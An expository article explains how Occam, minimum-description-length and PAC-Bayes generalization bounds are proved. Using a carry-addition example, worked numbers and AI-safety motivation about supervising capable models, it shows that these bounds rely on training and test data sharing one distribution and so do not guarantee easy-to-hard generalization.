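# Why Occam and PAC-Bayes generalization bounds do not license extrapolation to harder instances

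## Training on easy cases in order to answer hard ones

A generalization bound is a theorem that puts a ceiling on how often a rule, chosen because it did well on a sample of solved problems, will go wrong on problems outside the sample. *Occam bounds* give a lower ceiling to simpler rules, meaning those that take fewer bits to write down. *PAC-Bayes bounds* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") give a lower ceiling when the learner's final weighting of rules is close to its initial one. Both kinds of bound assume that the new problems come from the same source as the old ones.

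That supposition fails in a situation that matters a good deal to AI safety researchers. People train a model on the easy problems in some field, which they can reliably label with the correct answers, but they want it to solve problems that are too hard for them to label. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, call success at this *easy-to-hard generalization*. They point out that reliable labels soon run short, since even people with or working towards a PhD can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics questions wrong.

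*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses competition mathematics problems in five grades of difficulty. The models had problems, worked solutions and answers for the three lower grades, but only the questions for the two upper grades. These labels are good but cover only the easier problems, whereas in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) a weaker model labels the hard problems too and gets some of them wrong. The aim in both is much the same, to produce a model that does well where people cannot reliably supervise it.

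The need becomes pressing once AI systems are more capable than the people who supervise them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider plans to hand AI safety research over to AI agents. Much of that research has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. If people train an agent on their own approval of such work, the mistakes that survive will be the ones people tend to miss. One alternative is to improve the supervision, for instance by splitting a hard task into parts that a person can judge. The other is to train on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will then design good new ones. But as Bowkis and colleagues observe, people who cannot evaluate performance on the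 hard task cannot directly measure whether the skill carried over. They would need a good reason, such as a theorem, to expect it in advance.

Hase and colleagues list a few senses in which a problem can be "hard": only people with special training can solve it, or people take longer over it, feel less sure of the answer, disagree about it, or know a reliable method that takes a great deal of time and effort. These all describe difficulty for the person labelling the data, which may differ from difficulty for the model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of language models had answered them, and found that the ranking agreed only weakly with most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. The relevant difficulty here is the labeller's, since it determines which problems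 get into the training data.

### Error under a distribution

An *input* $x$ is a problem, and its *label* $y$ is the right answer. We assume that every problem has exactly one right answer, written $f(x)$. A *rule*, which textbooks call a hypothesis, is any function $h$ from inputs to answers that a learner may output. Trained neural networks and three-line programs can both be rules.

A *loss* puts a number on each mistake. The choice depends on the use: in an example from Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a fire alarm that misses a fire costs its owner a house, while a false alarm costs a call to the fire brigade. For questions with one right answer the usual choice is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, with no credit for a near miss. The *training error* of a rule is then simply the share of the $n$ training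 examples that it gets wrong:

$$\hat L(h,S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq y_i],$$

where $S$ is the training sample and the symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Anyone who has the data can compute this number. A rule whose training error is zero is *consistent* with the sample.

The *true error* concerns problems that nobody has looked at yet. To define it one needs a *distribution* $D$, which fixes how likely each problem is to turn up. The true error of $h$ under $D$ is the chance that $h$ errs on a problem that turns up in this way:

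$$L_D(h)=\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq f(x)].$$

The subscript is essential because a rule has a true error only relative to a distribution. Ordinary phrasing can easily hide this. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, describes the goal as learning the quality of a rule over all possible instances, then follows the standard practice of defining that quality as the expected error under the distribution that produced the sample. The two are not quite equivalent, since a rule can be wrong on every problem in some class and still have a true error of zero if the distribution gives that class no weight.

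Learning theory connects the two errors through an assumption about sampling. Examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) when each is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. In the standard protocol, as Seldin describes it, the learner receives an i.i.d. sample, returns a rule, and then faces new problems from the same distribution. The easy-to-hard setting has two distributions. The labelled training examples are i.i.d. draws from the *easy distribution*, $D_{\text{easy}}$, but the problems on which people will use the trained rule come from the *hard distribution*, $D_{\text{hard}}$. The same function $f$ gives the right answers in both cases, so only the distribution of problems changes.

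The question of whether a rule "generalizes" can mean two things. The first is whether the rule will do as well on fresh easy problems as it did on the training sample, that is, whether $L_{D_{\text{easy}}}(h)$ is close to $\hat L(h,S)$. It may not, because the learner chose the rule for its score on that sample. Seldin compares this choice to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by accident. The second is whether $L_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h)$ is small. This is like asking whether an archer who shoots well at twenty metres will also shoot well at seventy, which more trial shots at twenty metres do not settle.

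*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) raises the general question of why data from one distribution should tell us how to predict under a different one. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. In a set of cat and dog photographs, the top-left pixel always happens to be red. One rule tells cats from dogs. Another does the same when the pixel is red but swaps the two answers when it is yellow. The rules agree on every training photograph and every fresh photograph from the same source, so they have the same training error and the same true error under the training distribution. On photographs with a yellow top-left pixel, one rule is right exactly when the other is wrong.

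Learning theorists call many of their guarantees "distribution-free" because the guarantees hold whatever distribution produced the sample. But they bound the error only under that same distribution, and Seldin warns that they break down when new data come from a different one.

### Addition with and without carries

A small example illustrates this with exact numbers. The task is to add two whole numbers of equal length, column by column from right to left, as taught in school. When the digits in a column add up to ten or more, we write down the last digit of the sum and carry a one into the next column. A problem is *easy* if no column carries and *hard* if at least one does. So 352 + 416 is easy, and 357 + 416 is hard because 7 and 6 make 13. The imaginary labeller can add two digits when the result is a single digit, but has never learned to carry.

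*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) studies how small neural networks add. It breaks the school method into four steps: add the digits in each column, find which sums reach ten, work out where each carried one goes, and add it there. Easy problems, which Kruthoff calls "non-carry", need only the first step because every column sums to less than ten.

Easy problems become rarer as the numbers get longer. Suppose each digit is drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 9, with leading zeros allowed. Diaconis and Fulman (2013), in *Combinatorics of balanced carries*, give the chance that two random digits in base $b$ produce a carry as $\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{2b}$. In base ten this is 0.45, since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to ten or more. A column therefore avoids a carry with probability 0.55. As long as no column has carried, nothing is added to the next one,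 so the chance that a $k$-digit problem is easy is $0.55^k$, which is about 17% for three digits and about 0.25% for ten.

The easy distribution is uniform over the easy problems of a given length, and the hard distribution is uniform over the rest. In a sample of 5,000 easy ten-digit problems, each of the 55 digit pairs that do not carry appears about 90 times in each column. The other 45 pairs never appear, however large the sample, yet a typical hard ten-digit problem has about five carries.

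The example also shows how much room the definition of true error leaves. Let $q$ be the share of hard problems among random problems of a given length, and write $D_{\text{all}}$ for the uniform distribution over all of them. Then

$$L_{D_{\text{all}}}(h)=(1-q)\,L_{D_{\text{easy}}}(h)+q\,L_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h).$$

If a rule is right on every easy problem, the first term is zero. That alone does little to limit the rule's error on random problems, which can still be anywhere from 0 to 83% for three-digit numbers and from 0 to 99.75% for ten-digit numbers.

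Carries are a reasonable proxy for difficulty, at least in arithmetic. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) trained a network on addition without carries to find out what made the task difficult, and the network learned that version easily. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a study of how networks learn arithmetic, included a stress test on sums in which every column carries as much as it can, such as 999 + 999. Those networks had seen carries in training, and they stayed generally accurate, though less so as the number of addends grew. Addition is less worrying than other cases in one respect, because anyone can work out the right answer to a hard problem and check whether the learned rule produced it, whereas the supervisor of a more capable system would lack that check.

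### The tempting inference

Suppose a learner sees 5,000 easy additions and returns a rule that fits in a few lines of code and gets all 5,000 right. It is natural to infer that the rule will also work on hard additions. According to this argument, a few lines of code have no room for a table of 5,000 answers, and so short a rule could not plausibly fit that many cases by luck. The rule must therefore be the real procedure for adding, which works on hard problems as well as easy ones.

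People have applied this reasoning to much more than sums. Sterkenburg calls the idea that good methods favour simplicity an old trope of machine learning, and notes that both its defenders and its critics have drawn on theorems from learning theory. His own qualified defence concerns whole classes of rules, and does not generally justify trusting an individual rule because it is simple. Aaronson and colleagues trace the worry about unseen cases back to David Hume's question of why anyone should expect the sun to rise tomorrow, and to a puzzle that Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. An emerald is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green". The standard reply is that the colour change is an unnecessary complication, so one should prefer the simpler hypothesis, though Goodman objected that which one looks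 simpler depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Preferring the simpler hypothesis also excludes the rule that swaps cats and dogs when a pixel turns yellow, as nearly everyone would want.

The inference from easy cases to hard ones has respectable precedents and has worked in some cases. Experiments on language models give it mixed support. Hase and colleagues report strong transfer from easy to hard questions, but Kordi and colleagues find that transfer is often limited. The inference's weak point, if it has one, is the assumption that a rule that fits the easy cases must be the real procedure if it didn't fit them by luck. When a short rule gets a long run of answers right, luck is a poor explanation, but a different short rule might also get every easy problem right for some other reason.

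## How the Occam and description-length bounds work

The Occam bound quantifies how unlikely a short rule is to get thousands of answers right by luck. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* (Kearns and Vazirani, 1994) proves it for a finite collection of rules. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) proves a more general version in which rules can have different weights. Both proofs use little more than multiplication and addition of probabilities.

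### From one rule to every rule

Start with a single rule $h$ that somebody wrote down before seeing any data, and suppose that its true error $L_D(h)$ is greater than some number $\epsilon$. Each training example is a draw from $D$, so $h$ gets it right with probability less than $1-\epsilon$. The draws are independent, so the probability that $h$ gets all $n$ of them right is at most

$$(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}.$$

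A rule that errs on 5% of problems has about a 0.6% chance of getting 100 examples all right. But a learner picks its rule from a great many candidates after seeing the data. Out of a million rules with 5% error, nearly 6,000 would on average fit all 100 examples, and the learner might return any of them. So the proof has to limit the chance that even one bad rule fits all the examples.

We first choose a code that writes each rule $h$ as a string of bits, such that no rule's string is the beginning of another's. The number of bits in the string, $|h|$, is the rule's description length. We then fix a total probability of failure $\delta$ that we are willing to accept, say 1%, and divide it among the rules. Each rule gets the share $\delta 2^{-|h|}$, so every extra bit halves the share.

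These shares never add up to more than $\delta$. To see why, toss a fair coin over and over, write down a 1 for heads and a 0 for tails, and stop if the record spells out a rule. The chance of spelling out $h$ is $2^{-|h|}$. No single run of tosses can spell out two rules, because one string would then be the beginning of the other. The chances therefore add up to at most 1, which is the *Kraft inequality*:

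$$\sum_h 2^{-|h|}\le 1.$$

Now choose an error threshold for each rule so that its chance of surviving is no larger than its share. Setting $e^{-\epsilon n}=\delta 2^{-|h|}$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the threshold. The chance that at least one rule above its threshold survives is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every consistent rule satisfies

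$$L_D(h)\le\frac{|h|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Since this covers all the consistent rules at once, it makes no difference how the learner found the one it returns.

If a rule of 160 bits, about twenty characters of text, is right on all of 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the numerator is $110.9+4.6$ and the bound is about 1.2%. The bound is weaker for the few lines of code that got 5,000 easy additions right. If they run to 150 characters, or 1,200 bits, the bound is 17%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 84,000 examples. A table that stores 5,000 ten-digit sums needs about 100 bits per entry, which gives a bound of roughly 69. That bound is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. In general, the bound is vacuous once a rule uses more than about 1.4 bits per training example.

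Kearns and Vazirani apply the theorem to rules that demand a particular combination of features, such as "has a fever and no rash". With 20 yes-or-no features there are $3^{20}$ such rules, or about 3.5 billion, because each feature may be required, forbidden or ignored. Yet about 2,660 examples are enough to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that every rule consistent with them errs at most 1% of the time.

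Langford states the bound with an arbitrary weight $P(h)$ in place of $2^{-|h|}$, and calls the weights a "prior", in quotation marks, because they need not express anyone's beliefs. The weights must sum to at most 1, and the learner must fix them before seeing the examples. Otherwise it could give a weight of $1/2$, equivalent to a one-bit description, to whichever rule happened to fit.

### Rules that make some training errors

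For a rule with training errors, the proof needs a different first step. *Hoeffding's inequality* says that the training error of a fixed rule falls short of its true error by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to the rule's share, and adding the shares as before, gives a bound that holds for all rules together with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$L_D(h)\le\hat L(h,S)+\sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

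With 160 bits, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the square root is 7.6 percentage points, so a rule that gets 1% of its training examples wrong has a true error of at most 8.6%. Much of that is slack, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the fact that the number of mistakes in a sample varies less when mistakes are rare. Langford derives a sharper form of the bound that uses this fact and lowers the guarantee to 3.3%.

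An example from Langford shows how reusing the training data to estimate a rule's error widens the range for its true error. A rule that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If those are fresh test days, the true error lies between 30% and 47%, at a confidence level of about 90%. If they are training days, and the rule had a weight of 0.1 beforehand, the range widens to between 26% and 51%. Some widening is unavoidable. For any weights and sample size, Langford constructs a learning problem in which some rule's true error reaches the sharpest form of the bound with probability at least $\delta-\delta^2$, which is almost the full $\delta$ allowed. A better guarantee would require further information about the problem.

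### Where the training distribution enters

The proof uses the distribution only to bound the survival probability, not in the code, the shares or the final addition. A rule with true error above $\epsilon$ has a chance greater than $\epsilon$ of failing on each example, because the examples come from the same distribution that defines the error.

Suppose we try to prove the same thing about hard problems. The sample comes from $D_{\text{easy}}$, and a rule now counts as bad if $L_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h)>\epsilon$. We need a ceiling on the probability that a bad rule gets $n$ easy examples right. That probability is exactly

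$$\bigl(1-L_{D_{\text{easy}}}(h)\bigr)^n,$$

in which the hard error does not appear. If a rule is right on every addition without a carry and wrong on every addition with one, it survives with probability $1^n=1$. A larger sample doesn't lower this, and neither does a shorter description, because the shares are useful only when each bad rule is already unlikely to survive.

Similarly, the two rules for telling cats from dogs can differ in description length, but the theorem does not bound either rule's error on photographs with a yellow pixel.

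Langford writes that the only unverifiable assumption in this theory is that examples are drawn independently from $D$, and that users must judge in each application whether it holds. He thinks it is a reasonable approximation in weather forecasting if the days are far enough apart. The assumption fails when a model is trained on easy problems and used on hard ones, because the two distributions differ by design. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that any explanation of success on a new distribution needs some principle beyond the learning theory of the 1980s.

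### Minimum description length

Outside tidy examples, a learner often has to choose between a short rule that makes some mistakes and a longer one that makes fewer. The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, measures both in bits. Imagine sending the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. We could send a rule, followed by corrections wherever the rule is wrong. MDL selects the rule for which the whole message is shortest:

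$$T(h)=|h|+\text{bits needed for the labels once } h \text{ is known}.$$

For yes-or-no questions, a correction only has to say which examples the rule got wrong. If there are $k$ of them, it takes $\log_2(n+1)$ bits to state their number and $\log_2\binom{n}{k}$ bits to pick them out. Here are three imaginary rules for 10,000 examples, whose labels would take 10,000 bits to send without any rule:

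| Bits for the rule | Training errors | Bits for corrections | Total bits | True error at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 100 | 817 | 977 | 6.9% |
| 600 | 20 | 218 | 818 | 5.7% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 13 | 5,013 | 34.8% |

MDL picks the 600-bit rule. The last column, again with $\delta=0.01$, comes from a small change to the Occam proof. A rule with true error above $\epsilon$ makes exactly $k$ mistakes with probability at most $\binom{n}{k}(1-\epsilon)^{n-k}$. If we split each rule's share equally among the $n+1$ possible values of $k$, the same argument shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every rule satisfies

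$$L_D(h)\le\frac{T(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}.$$

When the examples are i.i.d., a short total description guarantees a low true error, but the guarantee is weak if the rule makes many training mistakes. If a rule gets 10% of its training examples wrong, this formula can't give a bound below 36%, however short the rule is. The shortest message also doesn't always give the best guarantee. Langford's sharper bound gives 3.3% for the 160-bit rule and 4.9% for the 600-bit rule, which reverses the order in the table. More data doesn't always fix this problem. In 2007, Peter Grünwald and John Langford constructed classification problems in which a standard form of MDL never approaches the best available error rate, however much data it receives.

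In 1991, Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved the stronger result that if the data are i.i.d. and the true distribution is on a countable list of candidates, MDL eventually selects that distribution and stays with it. Even this would not settle the hard cases, because MDL recovers the distribution that produced the examples. If every example is an addition without a carry, we could know that distribution perfectly and still not know what to do with a carry.

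MDL can run on any data, i.i.d. or not, because compressing a fixed list of labels is a well-defined task wherever the list came from. Kearns and Vazirani make the same point about Occam learning, which they define as finding a short rule consistent with a given sample. The definition assumes nothing about how the inputs were chosen. They find it unsatisfying because science aims to predict new observations as well as summarise old ones. Their theorem connects Occam learning to prediction, but it requires independent draws from a fixed distribution. They describe the result as a formal justification of Occam's principle, "albeit in a restricted setting".

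### Occam algorithms

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined what it means to learn a class of rules efficiently. Whatever the distribution, the learner must with high probability return a rule with low error, using an amount of data and computing time that grows only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) made the link between short rules and learning famous. It showed that a learner meets Valiant's definition whenever it has an *Occam algorithm*, a polynomial-time method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations.

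If the true rule takes $s$ bits, the learner may return a rule of up to $p(s)\,n^{\alpha}$ bits, where $n$ is the number of examples, $p$ is a polynomial and $\alpha$ is less than 1. The description may therefore grow with the sample, but only more slowly than the sample does. The Occam bound divides this length by $n$, which leaves a term proportional to $n^{\alpha-1}$ that shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the rule gets closer to a list of the data, and the number of examples required grows without limit.

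In a longer 1989 paper, *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer and colleagues explain why this leeway is useful. Finding the simplest rule can be computationally intractable, as when a learner must cover all the positive points in a plane with as few rectangles as possible while leaving out the negative ones. The leeway lets the learner settle for a rule that is much more compact than the data, even if it isn't the simplest. The early results assumed that every label was correct, and *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* extends them to samples with some wrong labels.

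A partial converse also holds. Board and Pitt proved in 1990 that an Occam algorithm exists for every efficiently learnable class that is closed under exception lists, meaning that changing any rule's answers on a finite list of inputs gives another rule in the class. The length of the rule their algorithm returned depended on the confidence level $\delta$. Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed that dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*.

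### The dispute over Occam's razor

Blumer and colleagues wrote in 1987 that, under very general assumptions, Occam's razor yields hypotheses likely to predict future observations. This does not prove that simpler rules are more trustworthy because they are simple. Judea Pearl had already warned against that reading in a 1978 analysis of the same kind. Sterkenburg reports Pearl's remark that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", and that any other set with the same number of rules would have given identical results. The same holds for the Occam bound. Its proof uses bit strings only to assign weights that add up to at most 1, and short strings get large weights because there are few of them. Abu-Mostafa points out in his lecture course, *Learning From Data*, that people think of simplicity as a property of a single rule, whereas the proofs concern the simplicity of a whole class.

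Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, supports this with a deliberately absurd example. He numbers all possible rules in some order and, before seeing any data, considers only those whose serial number is $m^{m^m}$, where $m$ is a prime no greater than $n$. For $n=10{,}000$ there are 1,229 such rules, and most have astronomically large serial numbers, so Shalizi takes them to be very long and complicated programs. If one of them nevertheless gets all 10,000 examples right, then with equal weights and $\delta=0.01$ its true error is at most 0.12%, a tenth of the bound for the 160-bit rule.

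One could object that "serial number $11^{11^{11}}$" is itself a short description, so these rules are simple after all in a language that includes arithmetic. Drawing 1,229 programs at random from all those a million bits long avoids this objection, because almost none of them will have a much shorter description in any ordinary programming language. The guarantee is the same, but there is no reason to expect that one of the 1,229 will fit the data. Pedro Domingos, whom Sterkenburg quotes, pointed out in 1999 that the theorems apply if "by good fortune" a rule in the chosen set agrees with the data, and that they give no guidance on choosing the set.

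Daniel Herrmann took the criticism further in 2020 with what he called an Anti-Occam algorithm. It considers only the most complex rules in a class, as many as an Occam algorithm would consider simple ones, and Herrmann says it needs no more examples than the Occam algorithm does. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that a class may have no most complex rules, because descriptions can get longer without limit. Shalizi, commenting later on the exchange, doubts that this reply is fair. He thinks Herrmann's algorithms are well defined but depend on how one chooses to represent the rules, as the original Occam algorithms do.

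Keinath-Esmail and Louis's more important reply is that an Occam algorithm may return rules at least as long as the true one, so the true rule is always among its candidates and at least one of them will fit. A learner who doesn't know the true rule's length can start with short rules and raise the limit until one fits. A learner using an arbitrary set of complicated rules would need some other reason to think that the set contained a good one. Keinath-Esmail and Louis consider this only a practical advantage. They agree with Herrmann that the theorems give no reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they note that Manfred Warmuth, a co-author of the 1987 paper, was among those who had already made similar criticisms.

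Sterkenburg defends simplicity only in whole classes of rules, and measures the complexity of a class by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. This can differ sharply from the number of adjustable parameters. The sine curves $\sin \alpha x$ have one parameter but an infinite VC dimension. For yes-or-no problems, a learner can be guaranteed to come close to the best rule in a class, whatever the distribution, if and only if the VC dimension is finite, and a lower dimension means that fewer examples suffice. People who want this guarantee therefore have a reason to express what they already know as simple a class as that knowledge allows.

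The guarantee is relative to the class of rules, so if every rule in the class is poor, the learner will find a poor one. A class with only one rule has a VC dimension of zero and leaves nothing to learn, so Sterkenburg treats prior knowledge as a check on the push towards simplicity.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) shows both pressures in an experiment. Learners had to infer a yes-or-no function of seven bits from 100 of the 128 possible inputs, using only functions no more complex than a chosen limit. When the limit was below the true function's complexity, learners typically could not fit the data. Error on the other inputs was lowest when the limit equalled that complexity. As the limit rose further, the error of a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the data increased linearly, as a simple Occam bound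 would suggest, while the error of a neural network with a strong bias towards simple functions hardly increased. In a related test, however, networks did poorly when the true function was very complex, whether their bias was strong or weak.

The critics are right that the theorem shows only that a small set of rules, or a large weight, chosen in advance is enough, and that simplicity is one way to choose. Sterkenburg and the reply to Herrmann show why it is often a sensible way. Whether it helps in a given case depends on whether the true rule is simple, which the theorem doesn't establish.

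Both sides are arguing about predictions on a single distribution. The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that people act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the distribution they learned from. Sterkenburg accepts the point but regards it as a concern about the scope of learning theory itself. Shalizi adds that Occam's razor is supposed to lead to the truth, whereas these theorems concern predictive accuracy. The two can conflict because, with limited data, a model known to be wrong sometimes predicts better than the correct one, which may have too many parameters to estimate.

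## How PAC-Bayes bounds work and what they certify for language models

An Occam bound covers one rule at a time, with a penalty that grows with every bit of the rule's description. That suits short programs better than neural networks, which can have billions of adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. Writing them all out takes a great many bits, even though many small changes to them would not affect the network's answers. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1998, cover a weighting over many rules. A learner that spreads its weight over all the rules that fit the data gets a smaller penalty than one that has to name a single rule.

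### Two forms of the bound

The *prior* $P$ is the weighting fixed in advance, as in Langford's version of the Occam bound, except that its weights sum to exactly 1. After seeing the sample $S$ of $n$ examples, the learner outputs a second weighting, the *posterior* $Q$, which it may find by any method, including ones that don't use Bayes' rule. For each new problem, we draw a rule at random according to $Q$ and use its answer, so the chance of a mistake is the average true error under $Q$, written $\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_D(h)]$.

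The price of moving from $P$ to $Q$ is the *KL divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

It is zero when the two weightings are the same. It grows as $Q$ moves weight onto rules that had little weight in $P$, and it is infinite if $Q$ gives any weight to a rule that had none in $P$.

McAllester's kind of bound puts this price under a square root. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

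$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_D(h)]\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat L(h,S)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The constants here follow from a theorem in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013) that holds for samples of at least eight examples.

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from a different form, due to Olivier Catoni. We pick a number $\lambda>0$ before seeing the data. Then, again with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

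$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_D(h)]\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat L(h,S)]+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the KL term but increases the constant term $\lambda/8n$. The best $\lambda$ depends on the KL divergence, which nobody knows in advance, so people try a short list of values and split $\delta$ among them. This form is useful because one can write down the posterior with the lowest bound. Its weights are proportional to $P(h)e^{-\lambda\hat L(h,S)}$, so each training mistake multiplies a rule's weight by $e^{-\lambda/n}$.

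### The proof in three steps

Catoni's form has a short proof, which takes the same route as *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016).

The first step is a *change of measure*, which replaces an average over the posterior with an average over the prior. Let $\varphi$ be any function that gives each rule a number. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\varphi(h)]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\!\left[\ln\frac{P(h)e^{\varphi(h)}}{Q(h)}\right]\le\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\!\left[e^{\varphi(h)}\right],$$

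because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The right-hand side no longer contains $Q$, so a limit on it will hold for every posterior at once.

The second step is a moment bound for each fixed rule. Take $\varphi(h)=\lambda\bigl(L_D(h)-\hat L(h,S)\bigr)$, which is $\lambda$ times the gap between true error and training error. Hoeffding's inequality, in its exponential form, limits the average of $e^{\varphi(h)}$ over all the samples that $D$ might produce:

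$$\mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}\!\left[e^{\lambda(L_D(h)-\hat L(h,S))}\right]\le e^{\lambda^2/8n}.$$

The same bound holds for every rule, so it also holds for the average over the prior $P$. Since $P$ does not depend on the sample, we can swap the averages over rules and samples. The quantity $Z(S)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}[e^{\varphi(h)}]$, which depends only on the sample, therefore has a mean of at most $e^{\lambda^2/8n}$.

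The third step is *Markov's inequality*, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\ln Z(S)\le\lambda^2/8n+\ln(1/\delta)$. Putting this into the first step and dividing by $\lambda$ gives Catoni's bound. Maurer's proof is similar but uses a different measure of the gap, whose exponential has a mean of at most $2\sqrt n$, and this produces the $2\sqrt n$ in McAllester's form.

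As in the Occam proof, the distribution $D$ enters at only one step. Here it is the second step, which requires the training error of a fixed rule to equal its true error on average over samples. Suppose instead that the sample comes from $D_{\text{easy}}$ and we replace $L_D(h)$ with $L_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h)$. For a rule that is right on every easy problem and wrong on every hard one, the gap is 1 in every sample, so the average of the exponential is $e^{\lambda}$. If such rules make up 0.3% of the prior and $\lambda$ is 900, then $\ln Z(S)/\lambda$ is above 0.99, and the resulting bound is vacuous. The standard PAC-Bayes bounds have no term for the shift between two distributions, though some other versions add one.

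The Occam bound is the special case in which $Q$ puts all its weight on one rule. The KL divergence then reduces to $\ln(1/P(h))$, which equals $|h|\ln 2$ when the prior weight is $2^{-|h|}$. This is the same description-length term as before. McAllester's form still has the extra $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, but the difference is small. For a 160-bit rule and 10,000 examples, McAllester's form adds 7.8 percentage points to the training error, compared with 7.6 for the Occam bound. When the prior is uniform over a finite set of rules, one can choose the best $\lambda$ in advance, and Alquier shows that Catoni's form then gives exactly the Occam bound.

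### What the KL term counts

Imagine a learner with $2^{20}$ rules, about a million, and a uniform prior over them. It sees 10,000 easy problems, and $2^{12}=4{,}096$ of the rules get all of them right. The posterior is uniform over these survivors. Each survivor's weight has gone up from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{-12}$, so the KL divergence is $\ln 2^8=8\ln 2$, or about 5.5. With $\delta=0.01$, McAllester's form gives

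$$\sqrt{\frac{5.5+9.9}{20{,}000}}\approx 2.8\%.$$

*PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) gives an older version of the bound, which yields 3.2%. Catoni's form yields 2.3% if we happen to choose $\lambda=900$, but more than 10% if we choose 100 or 10,000. Maurer's theorem yields the tightest figure if we don't simplify it into a square root. When the training error is zero, it bounds the true error at about 0.15%.

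Suppose 3,000 of the 4,096 survivors are wrong on every hard problem and the other 1,096 are right on all of them. A rule drawn from the posterior then fails on a hard problem 73% of the time. The bound is still 2.8%, and it would be 2.8% if none of the survivors failed or if all of them did. When the posterior is the prior restricted to the survivors, the KL divergence is the logarithm of one over the share of the prior that survived, here 1/256, so it does not depend on the survivors' answers to other problems.

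If we instead restrict the posterior to one group, the bound is 2.81% for the 3,000 rules that fail and 2.90% for the 1,096 that succeed. The bound is looser for the rules that succeed because there are fewer of them.

The bound improves as more rules fit the data, although more such rules can mean more disagreement about hard problems. The bound would have been 2.5% if 65,536 rules had fitted the data and 3.4% if only one had. Yet if we know that the correct rule is among the original million, the only rule that fits must be the correct one, so its error on hard problems is zero.

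### What the prior has to contain

The proof allows any prior, but a poor one gives a useless bound. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the best guarantee any posterior can achieve depends only on how much prior probability falls at each level of training error. A strong guarantee is therefore possible only if the prior gives enough probability to rules that do well on the training data.

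The average quality of the prior matters less. One of their examples has 500 training cases and two rules, one with no training errors and one that is wrong half the time. A uniform prior over the two rules has an average training error of 25%, but its best posterior gets an error bound of 6.2%. A prior that puts all its weight on a single rule with 10% training error gets a bound of 15.5% at best.

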